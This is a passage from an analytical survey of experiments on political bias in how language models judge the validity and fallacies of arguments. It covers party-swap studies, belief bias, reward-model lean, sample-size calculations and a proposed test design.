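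The other half are material inferences, in which the premises make the conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, and the meaning of the words matters. For example, a speaker thinks the Republican party is more competent on the issues that matter most to her, undocumented immigration and foreign policy, and so prefers Haley to Harris. In the invalid version, she thinks the party is less competent on them but still prefers Haley. Even the good version is defeasible in Walton's sense, since it would fail if Haley's views were unusual for a Republican. Material inferences are therefore closer than the other kind to the arguments people usually check for fallacies.

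The left-leaning material arguments use different issues, such as abortion access and healthcare. Gubelmann and Karray took the issues for each side from a YouGov poll about which party handles them better.

There were three basic material arguments for each side. Adding versions with negations, versions about male politicians (Donald Trump and Joe Biden) and invalid versions brought the total to 48. Each came in four layouts: unchanged, with the conclusion last, with the premises reordered, and with the irrelevant sentence "the sun rises every day" added. That gave 192 material arguments, and a similar procedure gave 192 formal ones.

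The models received these 384 arguments under nine prompts, which combined three wordings of the task with 0, 8 or 32 worked examples. Arguments used as examples could not also be test items, so there were 1,152 samples with no examples, 1,104 with 8 and 960 with 32, or 3,216 in all. A German-language set of the same size covered politicians from Switzerland's right-wing SVP and left-wing SP. Gubelmann and Karray chose Switzerland because its parties disagree about policy without the strong partisan identities found in the United States.

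They tested 16 model configurations. Twelve were open models from Meta, Google and Mistral (six models, each at two levels of numerical precision), two were open models adapted for German, and two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

### The weighted bias score

In this study a "positive" verdict means that the model called an inference valid. A false positive is therefore a bad argument that the model accepted, which is the reverse of a false fallacy flag. It is clearer to speak of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The score is:

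bias = [(right-leaning wrong acceptances − right-leaning wrong rejections) − (left-leaning wrong acceptances − left-leaning wrong rejections)] ÷ number of arguments per side

A negative score means the model favours the left. In Gubelmann and Karray's example, a model wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning and 150 left-leaning arguments, and wrongly rejects 30 right-leaning and 45 left-leaning ones. The calculation is (100 − 30) − (150 − 45) = −35. With 1,000 arguments per side, the bias is −35/1,000, or −3.5%.

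The formula reduces to the gap between the two sides' acceptance rates. For each side, wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections equals all acceptances minus all valid arguments. Both sides have the same number of valid arguments, so those totals cancel. A score of −3.5% means the model accepted left-leaning arguments 3.5 percentage points more often. The score therefore applies the standard of equal flag rates to a set in which both sides should be flagged at the same rate.

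However, the score combines two kinds of error, rejecting good arguments and accepting bad ones. If half the arguments in the example are valid, as in the real dataset, the model wrongly rejects 6% of good right-leaning arguments and 9% of good left-leaning ones, so by that measure it treats the left worse. It favours the left overall only because it also accepts 30% of the left's bad arguments, compared with 20% of the right's. A negative score therefore can't show that a model wrongly rejects the right's good arguments more often.

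### Scores in English and German

The models were not very accurate. In English they averaged 68% with no worked examples, 75% with 8 and 77% with 32. GPT-4o did clearly better than the others. With 32 examples it correctly judged 97% of the invalid English arguments and 99% of the valid ones, but only 69% of the invalid German ones. Mistral-7B accepted about three quarters of the invalid English arguments.

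The table gives the bias scores in percent, using the full-precision version of each open model.

| Model | English, 0 examples | English, 8 | English, 32 | German, 0 | German, 8 | German, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2 | −5 | −6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama3-70B | −4 | −4 | −4 | −7 | −4 | 2 |
| Llama3-8B | −9 | −6 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | −4 | 2 | −4 | −6 | 3 | 3 |
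| Gemma2-9B | −5 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | −10 | −12 | −9 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −4 | −6 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The English averages favour the left in all three settings, while the German averages are close to zero and don't consistently favour either side. Gubelmann and Karray expected more bias in the material arguments than in the formal ones, because the validity of material arguments is more open to interpretation. They found less, with an English average of −3% for the material arguments and −5% for the formal ones.

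GPT-4o showed almost no bias in either language, partly because it made so few mistakes in English. Its error rate there was about 2%, so its bias score could not have exceeded 4% in either direction even if every error had favoured the same side. Harder arguments would better test whether it treats the sides alike.

The political gap of a few points was also much smaller than the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence. When a valid argument contained a sentence about the sun rising every day, models without worked examples judged only about 20% of such arguments correctly. With examples, this rose to about 60%. Models so easily distracted are unreliable at judging arguments from any political side.

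Gubelmann and Karray report statistically significant left bias in 11 of the 16 configurations. The published significance levels overstate the evidence, because the test treats every verdict as a separate observation, including repeated verdicts on the same prompt from three runs. If the runs had been identical, correcting for the repetition would shrink the test statistics by a factor of √3, and one of the 11, Gemma2-27B at full precision, would no longer be significant. The same arguments also recur under nine prompts. If the prompts had made no difference either, the evidence would amount to 384 arguments, and even the largest statistic, −7.5 for Mistral-7B, would shrink to about −1.5. That figure understates the evidence, since prompts did change the verdicts and the test doesn't use the pairing between left and right.

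### Chess players and poker players

To see whether the models' lean was specific to politics, Gubelmann and Karray rebuilt the English set with chess and poker players in place of Democrats and Republicans. They ran it once on 14 configurations. The average score was −7%, in favour of chess, with either no examples or 8, but only −1% with 32. Because the political lean persisted with 32 examples, they concluded that it is more firmly rooted than the lean toward chess.

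Individual models differed widely from the average of −1%. With 32 examples, Llama3-70B favoured poker by 9 or 10 points, depending on its precision, while GPT-4o-mini favoured chess by 8. In absolute value, the 14 scores average 5.4 points for chess and poker and 4.7 for politics, so individual models treated chess and poker players about as unevenly as they treated the parties. The political results differ in that most of the models favoured the same party.

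### Flaws in the pairs

The formal pairs should differ only in which side they favor, but in the published lists they also differ in the order of names. The English arguments always introduce the Democrat before the Republican, so an argument that Harris is superior to Haley can name them in the same order throughout, while the matching argument for Haley has to reverse it. Four of the six left-leaning formal patterns keep a consistent order, compared with two of the six right-leaning ones. If models follow a consistent order more easily, they will accept more left-leaning arguments for reasons unrelated to politics.

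The Swiss arguments introduce the right-wing politician first, and the published chess and poker examples introduce the chess player first. Name order could help explain why the English scores lean left, why the German scores are to the right of the English ones, and why the control scores lean toward chess. It does not explain why the lean toward chess faded with 32 examples while the political lean remained. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of name order, though rerunning the experiments with the names in both orders would be enough.

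The German list has other problems. Two of its 12 valid formal patterns carry the wrong political label. One of them is labeled right-leaning even though it concludes that the SVP politician is the worse of the two. Another pattern has a garbled premise that compares SP politicians with themselves, and another reaches a conclusion that contradicts its premise. If these errors are also in the data, they would shrink any political lean in the German scores.

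The German set also changes both the language and the country. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested 11 models on political topics, found that on every topic the language of the prompt affected neutrality more than the choice of model did. The near-zero German scores could therefore reflect the language, Swiss politics, the labelling errors or the order of the names.

Even without these flaws, the study would be weak evidence about current models. All 16 configurations date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models have replaced them. The arguments are also schematic. Few people defend a politician by claiming that everyone in her party is superior to everyone in the other party, and a model that treats the parties evenly in these templates may not do so in a newspaper column.

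### When a swap changes more than the side

Swapping the parties can also change how plausible a premise is. Suppose someone argues that a Republican senator will vote for a new restriction on abortion because Republicans usually do. The argument is reasonable, though its conclusion isn't certain. If the argument is about a Democratic senator and Democrats instead, the premise is false, and a labeller has good reason to reject the argument. Different verdicts on these two versions would reflect knowledge of American politics rather than bias.

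Swapping the parties in an argument can change whether its premises are true. This doesn't affect the validity of a formal inference, so a model that judges the validity of the two versions differently has made a mistake. Informal fallacies are harder to test because several of the critical questions used to judge them concern facts outside the argument. A swap is fair only if those questions have the same answers for both versions.

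Gubelmann and Karray dealt with this by changing the issues along with the parties, since few people think Republicans are more competent than Democrats at protecting access to abortion. But the two versions then differ in subject as well as side. A model that rejects more arguments about immigration than about healthcare will appear to have a political lean even if it ignores the parties. The material arguments also move from a party's competence to a particular politician, so their strength depends on how typical that politician is. If Trump is more or less typical of his party than Biden is of his, the two versions are not equally strong.

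Using invented politicians avoids some of these problems. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 political sentences in six languages, and models judged the sentiment of each sentence toward the person named. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones made the verdicts more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The models were evidently using information about the real politicians that the task did not call for.

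### Swaps that score quality instead of validity

More recent experiments ask models to grade arguments. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of claims from 1 to 7. Some claims were single sentences with no supporting argument, each paired with a version that differed only by a negation. One model gave 1 to the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and 6 to the statement that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither offers any evidence. For harmful claims, the average gap between the two ratings ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to about 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8b. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric, not whether they agreed with the claim, did not eliminate the gap.

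The same problem appeared when seven models graded well-written essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. When the conclusion was a harmful stereotype, Gemma-2-9b-it took off 3.4 points and GPT-4o-mini took off 2.8, but Llama-3.1-8B took off only 0.2.

These pairs set true claims against false ones, or decent claims against harmful ones, so a model's scores might reflect a preference for truth. To rule that out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and further trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating for the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These cases are striking, and the average shifts were between one and two points. Because Anvik doesn't exist, the new ratings can't reflect facts about him and must come from the training documents.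 A model trained on text that is kinder to one party might grade that party's arguments more generously in the same way, but this is an inference, since the experiment involved neither parties nor fallacy labels.

Other minimal pairs in the same project changed only the group. GPT-4o-mini rated "Atheists are moral" 5 for persuasiveness, "Muslims are moral" 3 and "Jews are moral" 2. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) sets out a similar test for parties and leaders in India and the United States. The model sees two statements that differ only in the party or leader and has to choose which is more logically plausible. Despite the terms "persuasiveness" and "logically plausible", neither test involves reasoning from premises to a conclusion. They can reveal an attitude toward a group, but a model with such an attitude might still judge arguments fairly.

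Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Research quality evaluations in conflicting areas of sociology*, had ChatGPT score 1,490 journal articles from eight pairs of rival schools of thought, while playing a follower of one school, an opponent or a neutral assessor. Comparing scores for the same article across roles isolates the effect of the role. A gap between two schools' scores is harder to interpret, because the articles differ and one school's may be better. A swap experiment would give the model two versions of one study, with the same methods and opposite political findings. No one seems to have published such an experiment with language models.

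### Results that favour the right or neither side

Gubelmann and Karray found exceptions to the left lean. Gemma2-9B favoured the right by 3 points in English when given worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini favoured it slightly in German. MIT News reports that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, also generally leaned left, but that the lean was weakest or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

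The lean can also depend on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares nine flagship models on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and on real Swiss referendums. The models were progressive on the questionnaire but closer to the centre on the referendums. A model's left lean on a political questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about how it will judge a particular argument.

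In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge compared arguments by four other models that had debated both for and against their own prior views. The judge tended to rate the arguments against the debaters' views as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The experiment did not swap the parties in the same argument, because the debaters wrote different arguments for each side, and they may have worked harder on positions they did not share. Still, the result shows that a model's opinions don't reliably predict which of its arguments will be rated higher.

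*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes closer to informal fallacies because it tests loaded questions about German parties. Loaded questions assume something false, and logic textbooks count them as a fallacy. When one of OpenAI's GPT models had the correct knowledge, it rejected the false assumption most often in questions about the far-right AfD (57%), followed by the left-wing Die Linke (52%). That looks more like extra caution about parties at both extremes than a preference for the left. However, when its knowledge was weak, the model still tended to reject false claims linked to the AfD, more than it did for other parties. The study is cautious about calling this political bias.

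Hiding the parties' identities is a useful check on a swap experiment. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had a version of Claude score pairs of answers about international conflicts, with the two countries swapped between answers. Claude and a second judge then rescored some pairs with the countries masked, and the scores hardly changed. But the judges were looking for differences between two answers, which is easier to do impartially than judging whether a single argument is good.

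### A direct test for informal fallacies

A direct test would ask language models to apply fallacy labels to arguments that vary independently in scheme, in whether they pass the critical questions, and in political side. PsyPost describes a somewhat similar experiment with people, who rated good and bad arguments about eight political topics. Whether participants agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did, which the researchers could measure because agreement and quality varied separately.

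One invented set of four arguments could concern a bill to repair rural bridges, introduced by a fictional senator:

| | Democratic senator's bill | Republican senator's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fallacious | The bill will make the bridges safer, because an engineer who inspected them says so and other inspectors agree. | The same text |
| Fallacious | The bill will make the bridges safer, because a popular actor says so. | The same text |

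The test would repeat this pattern with other schemes. For the personal attack, a good argument might urge caution about the senator's cost estimate because he owns a construction firm that would get the work, while a fallacious one would dismiss the estimate because he is divorced.

The argument is about bridges because neither party is closely associated with the issue and swapping the parties doesn't change the critical questions. However, such a test would miss a model that ignores party names but is harsher on arguments for tax cuts than on arguments for a higher minimum wage. Detecting that requires a second set of arguments on real issues, which cannot be exact mirror images of each other. Annotators from both parties would have to judge these arguments, and the researchers would keep only the ones that both groups consider good or both consider fallacious. They would also need to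 match the arguments' tone. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues built pairs of German claims that state the same facts in kinder or harsher words, which shows how easily wording can change a claim's political connotation.

A third version of each bridge argument that names no party would give a baseline. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* uses this approach for gender, with stereotyped, reversed and neutral versions of the same puzzle. In a political test, the neutral version would show whether a gap came from harshness toward one party or leniency toward the other.

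Models flag more or less depending on how the question is put, so researchers should test each argument with both a yes-or-no prompt and one that asks for the name of the fallacy. Any worked examples in the prompt should have balanced answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a model judge accepted about 82% of answers when most of its examples were acceptances, roughly 16 to 27 points more than with comparable sets that did not lean that way. A similar lean toward rejection had little effect. Researchers should also alternate which party comes first, and count refusals by side instead of discarding them. Gubelmann and Karray had to drop outputs that contained no usable verdict, which made up almost 30% of outputs in the worst case (Mistral-7B in German without examples).

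### How many arguments the test needs

The main comparison is between the two sides' false-positive rates. Suppose the true rates are 16% for one side and 20% for the other. For two separate sets of arguments, the usual formula for the number needed per side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real gap, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Filling in the rates:

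n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,440

So the test needs about 1,440 non-fallacious arguments per side, or 2,880 altogether. Comparing detection rates requires fallacious arguments as well. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| False-positive rates | Non-fallacious arguments per side |
|---|---|
| 16% and 18% | about 5,530 |
| 16% and 20% | about 1,440 |
| 16% and 26% | about 260 |

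There is too little existing material for this. Scheme Foils derives 655 scheme-matched arguments from CoCoLoFa. Even if all of them were political and split evenly between the sides, they would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about nine points or more from a base of 16%. Results for individual schemes also require more arguments. Dividing 1,440 arguments per side equally among four schemes would leave 360 per side for each scheme, enough to detect a gap of about eight points or more.

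Exact swaps need fewer arguments because each argument is compared with its own swapped version, and only the pairs with different verdicts provide information about bias. Suppose the verdict changes in 10% of pairs, with 7% flagged only in the Republican version and 3% only in the Democratic one. The gap is again four points, but about 490 pairs are enough to detect it. If the verdict changes in 20% of pairs, split 12 to 8, the test needs about 980. The set of bridge arguments could therefore be much smaller than the set of arguments on real issues.

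All these figures assume that the arguments are independent, but reworded copies of a template are not independent. If each argument appeared in eight versions and the verdicts on them had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would have to be 1 + 7 × 0.5, or 4.5, times as large. The unpaired test would then need about 6,480 texts per side, based on 810 different arguments. Gubelmann and Karray's English set has 3,216 samples, but they come from only a handful of basic arguments on each side.

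## Experiments on how a conclusion's content affects judgments of reasoning

Party-swap experiments keep an argument's reasoning and change the side it favours. Psychologists have long used a related method, which keeps an argument's logical form and changes how believable its conclusion is. For example, it is valid to argue that if everything made of plants is healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, then cigarettes are healthy. Many people reject this argument because they know that cigarettes are harmful, but more people accept the same argument about salads. This tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias. Democrats and Republicans find different conclusions believable, so belief bias can make them disagree about logic as well as policy. A language model could make the same mistake if it rated one party's conclusions as more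 believable.

### Political syllogisms

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave Americans syllogisms about politics. Their first study had 924 participants from a psychology website (490 liberals, 110 moderates and 324 conservatives). Each judged 16 arguments, half of them valid. Half of the arguments had conclusions that liberals tend to believe, such as that abortion is not murder, and the rest had conclusions that conservatives tend to believe, such as that tax increases harm the economy. The researchers told participants to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

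Participants judged 73% of the arguments correctly, and their mistakes depended on their politics. With each step toward the conservative end of the ideology scale, the odds of accepting a conservative argument rose by a factor of 1.49 relative to the odds of accepting a liberal one. This factor was about the same for valid and invalid arguments. Conservatives were therefore too lenient with invalid arguments for conservative conclusions and too harsh on valid arguments for liberal ones, and liberals made the opposite mistakes. Participants also responded to validity, which multiplied the odds of acceptance by 8.6.

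The second study used more conversational arguments. In one, a judge believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that no one has the right to end the life of a fetus. That doesn't follow, because her first belief covers only things that are not persons. The 1,489 participants first had a short training session in logic, but judged only 53% of the arguments correctly, barely better than guessing. Their politics still affected their ratings. The effect was weaker in a third study, which used a nationally representative sample of 552 liberals and 557 conservatives. More conservative participants rated arguments for conservative conclusions as more logical, but ratings of arguments for liberal conclusions did not clearly depend on ideology.

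In the third study, conservatives agreed with the conservative conclusions more than with the liberal ones by 1.48 points on average, while liberals preferred the liberal conclusions by only 0.39 points. The arguments therefore gave conservatives more opportunity to show belief bias, so the study is not evidence that conservatives are more biased. Gampa and colleagues say that their data cannot settle which side is more susceptible. The two groups did equally well on syllogisms with no political content.

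### The dispute over which side is more biased

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, covering 51 studies with 18,815 American participants. Each study had to ask participants to judge information that came in two nearly identical versions, one that suited their politics and one that did not. In a classic example from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies on whether the penalty deters murder. Both groups rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their views. In another example, from 2003, Democrats and Republicans preferred a welfare policy when told their own party supported it.

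The average correlation between how well the information suited a participant's politics and how favourably the participant judged it was 0.245. This is equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. When Ditto and colleagues compared the two sides within each study, the average difference was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038.

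Results varied a lot around that average. They estimate that the true difference in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.175 in one direction to 0.175 in the other. In one sample on gun control, the effect was 0.35 for conservatives and 0.07 for liberals. In another, it was 0.27 for liberals, while conservatives leaned slightly against their own side (−0.25). Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones (0.27 against 0.14), so the overall figure may be somewhat too high. But publication made no clear difference to the comparison between the sides.

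In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and materials in ways that tended to hide differences between the two groups, and that other research finds epistemic virtues to be more common among liberals. They also argued that the experiments do not measure irrational bias, because it is reasonable to evaluate new information in light of prior beliefs.

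On the choice of topics, Ditto and the same co-authors (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that most of the studies were not designed to compare the two sides, and that researchers, who are mostly liberal, might just as easily have overlooked liberal bias. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of all political topics. This seems right, but it means that the meta-analysis supports equal average bias only on the topics psychologists happened to study, which include abortion, taxes, health care and global warming.

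Their answer about rationality relies on Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one claim over another. Suppose a reader puts the chance that the death penalty deters murder at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A careful study then finds no deterrence, a result three times as likely if the penalty doesn't work as if it does. The odds fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%. The reader can reasonably go on believing in deterrence, because Bayes' theorem takes the old belief into account. Ditto and the co-authors object to using the old belief a second time, to judge that the study must be poor. Someone who did that consistently could never learn from good evidence on the other side. Ditto and the co-authors therefore included only studies that asked people to judge the new information itself,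 and left out those that measured only their general attitudes afterwards.

Baron and Jost still have a point about some of these judgments. Readers rarely see everything the researchers did, so a surprising result is some evidence of a hidden error. A labeller also often has to use its own knowledge to answer Walton's critical question about whether other experts agree. But this defence does not cover the errors that Gampa and colleagues found. A syllogism's validity can be judged from its text alone, so whether the conclusion is true has no bearing on the correct answer.

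### Belief bias in language models

According to *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ando and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models also reasoned worse when a conclusion contradicted common sense, and two more papers reported similar errors in 2024. The models in those studies are now obsolete. Newer tests show that the bias persists in some models and has almost disappeared in others.

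In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each: one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and believability agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the most affected one.

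However, a habit of rejecting arguments can look like belief bias on this measure. Half of the syllogisms used invented words, and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which logic and believability agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they conflicted. A model that always answered "invalid" would judge 78% of the first group correctly and 26% of the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the conclusions. The small gaps for the best models are more informative, since a model with a strong habit of rejecting arguments could not have achieved them.

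Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones. Their 1,280 syllogisms have conclusions that are obviously true, such as that some dogs are canines, or obviously false, such as that some dogs are cats. They measured how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is true, and how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is false. The content effect is the average of these two differences. They tested ten models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table gives the error rates of the two models they describe most fully. The newer one is Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

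| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion: wrongly rejected | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Valid, false conclusion: wrongly rejected | 39% | 7% | 39% | 8% |
| Invalid, true conclusion: wrongly accepted | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion: wrongly accepted | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
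| Content effect | 35 points | under 10 points | 21 points | under 2 points |

When they answered directly, both models rejected 39% of the valid arguments that had false conclusions. A fallacy-finding tool that made such errors would flag valid arguments as fallacious. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these errors, and across all ten models it significantly reduced the content effect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid, which gave a direction that represents validity inside the model. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine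 similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated concepts, used as controls, had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

They then added the plausibility direction to a model's activations while it judged validity. This could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", which is good evidence that the overlap causes errors. Models in which the two directions were more alike also tended to have larger content effects. A correction that separated the directions reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

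None of these syllogisms are political, and nobody appears to have published a version of Gampa and colleagues' experiment with language models. The closest political test is Gubelmann and Karray's, in which most models slightly favoured left-leaning arguments, but they did not measure how believable the models found each conclusion. Still, the error rates above give an idea of how large a political gap belief bias could cause. Let *u* be the share of a side's conclusions that a model considers false. For valid arguments:

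gap in false flags = (*u* for B − *u* for A) × (rejection rate for false conclusions − rejection rate for true ones)

Suppose a model considers 30% of side A's conclusions and 50% of side B's to be false. With Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers, the gap between the sides would be 0.2 × 39, or about 8 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, it would be only about 1 point. These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that political conclusions affect a model as strongly as the claim that some dogs are cats. Step-by-step reasoning may also help less with informal arguments, which leave more to judgment than syllogisms do.

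### Attempts to reproduce human motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means processing information in a way that leads to a conclusion one already wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (January 2026), Pate, He and colleagues repeated four political experiments with ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original experiments asked 8,558 participants in total for their opinions on subjects such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts. Some participants read that they would have to justify their party affiliation, or that the parties were sharply divided on the issue, which encouraged them to follow their party. Others read that they would have to justify their opinion, which encouraged accuracy. The models read the same texts and answered the same questions.

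The researchers compared the average human and model answers across the experimental conditions, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were much lower. In two experiments, people and models also rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy. Their ratings agreed moderately in one and hardly at all in the other.

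Pate and colleagues conclude that the models do not imitate human motivated reasoning, but this does not show that the models are evenhanded. A request to justify a party affiliation is unlikely to affect a model that has none. A model that leaned left equally in every condition could still have a correlation with human answers close to zero, because the correlation depends only on how answers change between conditions. Models respond differently when researchers assign them a political persona, but that is a separate kind of experiment.

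The researchers also found that people tended to support a policy more when they rated the arguments for it as stronger, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. The researchers treat this weaker link as a fault, which it is in a model meant to simulate voters. But a model that labels fallacies would ideally rate arguments somewhat independently of its own opinions, and a low correlation could reflect either that independence or mere inconsistency.

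Many models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers for all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give enough for any. For some models, the number of missing answers depended on what the text said, such as whether it contained a cue to follow a party. If a labeller declines more often for one side's arguments, excluding those refusals from the analysis could hide uneven treatment.

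### Where a political lean could come from

Belief bias can produce uneven fallacy labels only if a model finds one side's conclusions more plausible. Such a difference could come from the training that makes models helpful and truthful, in which developers often use reward models to score answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) is the research behind the MIT News report of left-leaning reward models. The study first tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

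Because these reward models had learned from people's preferences, which could be political, the researchers trained new ones only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of model and four sets of facts: science, information from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They searched the training data for political content, found that it made up at most about 2%, and removed it. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) also reports that larger models lean further left, and suggests that training data is the most likely cause.

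The results by topic offer only limited support for the explanation that the left-leaning statements were more often true. If the new reward models had simply learned to recognise facts, one might expect the largest left lean on climate change, where much of the dispute is about scientific findings. The lean was largest on labour unions, followed by LGBTQ rights, renewable energy and immigration, while climate change came sixth of the 15 topics listed. The models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. Many of these disputes are at least partly about values, so learning scientific and everyday facts would not settle them.

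Fulay and colleagues also checked whether style could explain the result, as it might if false statements and right-leaning ones both used words like "not" more often. They trained a simple program that could learn little except short sequences of words. Its political lean resembled the reward models' on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets, so style probably explains only part of the result. They leave the cause open. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have worded one side's positions more appealingly. The statements also contain no reasoning, so preferring one is not judging an argument.

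The text that models learn from in the first place is another possible source. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict the words of different parties. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on what came before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text *t* that is *L* tokens long:

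perplexity = 2^(−(1/*L*) × log₂ P(*t*))

If a model gives each token a probability of 1/16 on average (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 16. A higher perplexity means the text is less expected. The study covered ten models, 37 languages, party manifestos, and speeches in national parliaments and the European Parliament.

For manifestos in ten languages, the researchers ranked five party families by a related measure that adjusts for text length. Scores could range from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and a model that treated the families alike would give each a 2.

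| Party family | Range of scores across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Every model was worst at predicting nationalist and radical-right texts. But the models predicted conservative texts better than those of liberal parties and the socialist left, so they don't favour the left in general. In the European Parliament, they were best at predicting the two largest groups, one centre-left and one centre-right, and predicted the Greens less well than one of the Eurosceptic groups on the right. In Portugal, they predicted both the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega badly. The models seem to favour mainstream parties, perhaps because their training data contains more text similar to what those parties write.

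Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model agrees with a text. A speech may be hard to predict because it is unusual or badly written, and a model may easily predict a slogan that it would call false. Models did tend to translate a party's speeches worse when those speeches had higher perplexity. They might also misunderstand the arguments of less familiar parties and so label them wrongly, but Lerner and Yvon did not test this.

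### The argument that alignment makes a left lean inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers cannot avoid a left lean without giving up their own goals. Alignment, in this sense, means training models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The argument has three main premises:

1. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of the left. Values that conservatives tend to stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, are missing from developers' guidelines.
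2. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict that side more often.
3. The political lean of current models comes mainly from this training, not from the internet text they learned from earlier.

Hagendorff concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that calling this lean a bias misunderstands alignment. On this account, a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm or give false claims as much weight as true ones.

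The first premise describes a real imbalance in current guidelines, but developers could add other values or interpret harm differently. Hagendorff notes that Meta and xAI have tried to move their models away from the left. The argument therefore shows that a lean is likely under one interpretation of harmlessness, but not that it is inevitable.

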